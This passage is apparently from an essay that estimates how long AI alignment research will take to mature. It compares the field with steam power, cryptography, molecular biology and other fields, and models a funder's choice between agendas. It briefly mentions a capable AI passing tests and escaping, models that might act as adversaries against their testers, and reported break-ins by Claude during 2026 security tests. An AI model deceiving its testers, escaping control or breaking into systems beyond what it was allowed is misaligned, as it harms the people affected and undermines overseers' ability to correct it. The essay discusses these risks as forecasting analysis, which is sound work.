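Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, makes the same point with steam power. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, and reportedly drove it into a wall. Steam pumps are stationary, so engineers had learned nothing about braking from 71 years of using them. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765 if any mistake would kill them. He expects that a method will similarly work on one AI model and fail on the next. A little tinkering would fix the problem, he thinks, but the new model will be capable enough to pass the tests and escape first.

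Suppose a method that works on today's systems has an 80 percent chance of working on a far more capable one. If researchers can retry, they need 1.25 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.8). If they can't retry, there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and extra years help only if researchers can use them to raise the 80 percent chance.

The best reply is that developers increase capability in steps, and each step gives them failures to study. Claude's break-ins during security tests in 2026 did real harm, but Anthropic could investigate them and rerun the model to see what would have stopped it. The reply works if the first system that could kill everyone closely resembles its predecessor, but not if the two differ as much as a vehicle and a pump. The objection lengthens the time estimate, but it mainly lowers the chance of success at any date.

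### If the systems change

New York had more than 100,000 working horses in the 1890s, and an engineer might well have spent a career clearing their dung from the streets. Cars removed that problem and created new ones, such as high-speed collisions, which nobody could have solved by studying horses. Alignment research has already been through one such change, from the hand-designed goal systems of 2001 to trained models.

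This objection hurts slow agendas far more than fast ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that AI changes so much that an agenda must start again from nothing. If it needs *n* uninterrupted years, the average wait is

(0.95⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.05 years.

That comes to about 13 years for a ten-year agenda and 73 years for a thirty-year one.

The assumption that a change in how AI is built would force alignment research to start again from nothing is extreme. Researchers first used human preferences to train a simulated robot, and within five years developers were using the method on chatbots. People who work on agent foundations hope their work will carry over more fully, because a theory that covers any goal-directed system would still apply if developers built those systems differently. A change could also make the problem easier, as cars did for the problem of horse dung in cities.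 On balance, the objection pushes the forecast later, especially for work on the details of current models.

### If the systems work against their testers

Unlike a boiler, a capable AI system might try to pass its inspection. If so, cryptography and computer security are the best guides among the five fields. Cryptography took 47 years to reach reliable practice, and computer security took at least 59.

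Some alignment researchers think the comparison with security is misleading. They argue that the training procedure has no plans of its own, so developers face an adversary only if they have already made a model with bad goals. Others answer that even earlier, when developers choose what to reward, they need to be as careful as if they faced an attacker, because a careless choice is how they would end up with such a model.

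Both sides agree that a misaligned model could be an adversary, but they disagree about how often training will produce one. The evidence so far is mild, since Anthropic found that the models in its security incidents had been reckless but had not hidden what they did. More capable models may behave differently.

Human adversaries have also sped up some research, as rival cryptographers did when they broke the knapsack scheme. Alignment researchers can likewise have people and models attack their methods. So adversaries are a reason to expect reliable practice to take longer, but they won't necessarily delay the first useful results.

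### Better tools and partial results

Researchers can now share results within hours and search the whole literature from a desk, but this has not shortened the time new techniques take to mature in the older fields. CRISPR editing took slightly longer than recombinant DNA to produce a medicine, and lattice cryptography took ten years longer than the first public-key methods to reach a US government standard. AI that does the research itself could have a much larger effect, though tests that take a fixed time would limit the gain.

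One prominent plan, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the delay as "a cautious decade spent solving alignment". Larsen spoke less precisely of "maybe a decade or so" in Axios' *First look* (2026). A solution in 2040 would come 39 years after Yudkowsky's plan and 20 years after the newest agendas began. That would be faster than any of the long counts, so the plan implicitly assumes that alignment will mature faster than the older fields or will not need a long track record.

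Alignment may not need a complete theory. Companies used RSA for years before anyone had a practical encryption scheme with a security proof. Steamboats became much safer while engineers still misunderstood how boilers make steam. If partial results like these are enough for alignment, the short count of 13 years is the right one, and the 2014 and 2020 agendas could help by 2027 and 2033, respectively.

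How reliable a technology needs to be depends on the stakes. Travellers accepted steamboats that still killed people, but a missile defence that stops 95 percent of warheads would be a failure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without a great advance in medicine. Someone who also counts future generations would see much more at stake in a catastrophe and would wait for safer methods.

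### Doubts about Kuhn's stages

Miller's estimate relies on Kuhn's idea that a field passes from competing schools of thought to normal science. Some alignment researchers doubt that this fits their field. They point out that Kuhn supported his stages mainly with case studies, and that he wrote about sciences such as physics, whose members can disagree about what would count as progress. Alignment researchers mostly agree on what they want to build but are unsure how to build it.

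If the critics are right, researchers could make progress without waiting for a new generation, which would shorten the estimate. The effect is small for estimates based on recorded intervals, because the intervals in the five histories are years between dated events and don't depend on Kuhn's theory. One of the critics' arguments also supports a longer estimate. They expect theories of AI agents to look more like biology than physics, with much detail left to work out after researchers agree on the outline. Molecular biologists had the whole genetic code by 1966, but their first drug took another 16 years.

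### The freedom to choose a convenient history

Guzey's *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* compares alignment to alchemy, flying machines and neural networks, which all looked hopeless for a long time and then changed quickly. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might be one million to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew two months later. Guzey concludes that alignment may be about to become a real science, but admits not knowing whether this is happening now.

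Someone with the opposite hunch could choose cryonics, the HIV vaccine and the P versus NP problem, and conclude that alignment will make no progress for decades. Both sets of examples are accurate, but each reflects the hunch of the person who chose it. The same objection applies to the five fields above. Replacing boilers with penicillin, which took 22 years from Fleming's observation to reliable use, would lower the median long count to 58.

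Choosing the milestones before counting removes some of this freedom, but someone still has to choose the fields. Snodin advises readers of his comparison to start from the thought "for these 10 technology fields, our data shows" and then consider how far each lesson carries over. Kahneman advised trying several reference classes to see whether they give similar forecasts. For alignment they do not, so forecasters should widen their range in both directions rather than report a single year, which hides most of the uncertainty.

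### What a funder could infer

A funder in 2026 might have two proposals, one expected to produce results in ten years and the other in thirty. The funder can estimate how likely each is to finish before AGI by fitting a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, to the published survey medians.

| Forecast | Chance that AGI is over 10 years away | Chance that it is over 30 years away |
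|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 33% | 4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | 87% | 50% |

Under the safety leaders' forecast, the thirty-year agenda is worth funding ahead of the ten-year one only if its chance of working, multiplied by the value of the result, is about eight times as high. Under the experts' forecast, it needs to be only 1.7 times as high. The funder's view of AI timelines could therefore decide which agenda to fund before anyone evaluates the research.

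The funder also has reason to doubt the proposals' own dates, since Kahneman's textbook team expected to need about two more years and took eight. The ten-year proposal is most believable if it builds on a published result that other groups have repeated, because three of the five older fields reached practical use 13 years after such a result. If its central idea has yet to be found, the funder should treat it more like the thirty-year proposal.

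Organising a field can take less time than making its methods reliable. Ord recalls that ten years ago the political scientist Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that money meant to reduce the risk of an AI takeover does the most good if AI research becomes fully automated in closer to ten years than two, since new projects need time to hire and train people. Its estimates are rough, but they favour the ten-year proposal over a one-year rush or a thirty-year programme.

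The thirty-year proposal gains most from a slowdown. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer. A funder could follow that advice by paying for work that would help almost immediately and supporting the slow agenda in stages of about five years. According to Snodin, studies of citation patterns can predict with some success which research areas will grow over roughly that period.

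The funder could not infer how likely either agenda is to work, because the five histories contain no failed agendas and a base rate for whole fields is weak evidence about one research group's idea. One reader of Apart's 2022 forecast suggested tracing the outcomes of projects in an old category of grants from the US National Science Foundation or DARPA. A single grant resembles an alignment agenda more than a whole field does.
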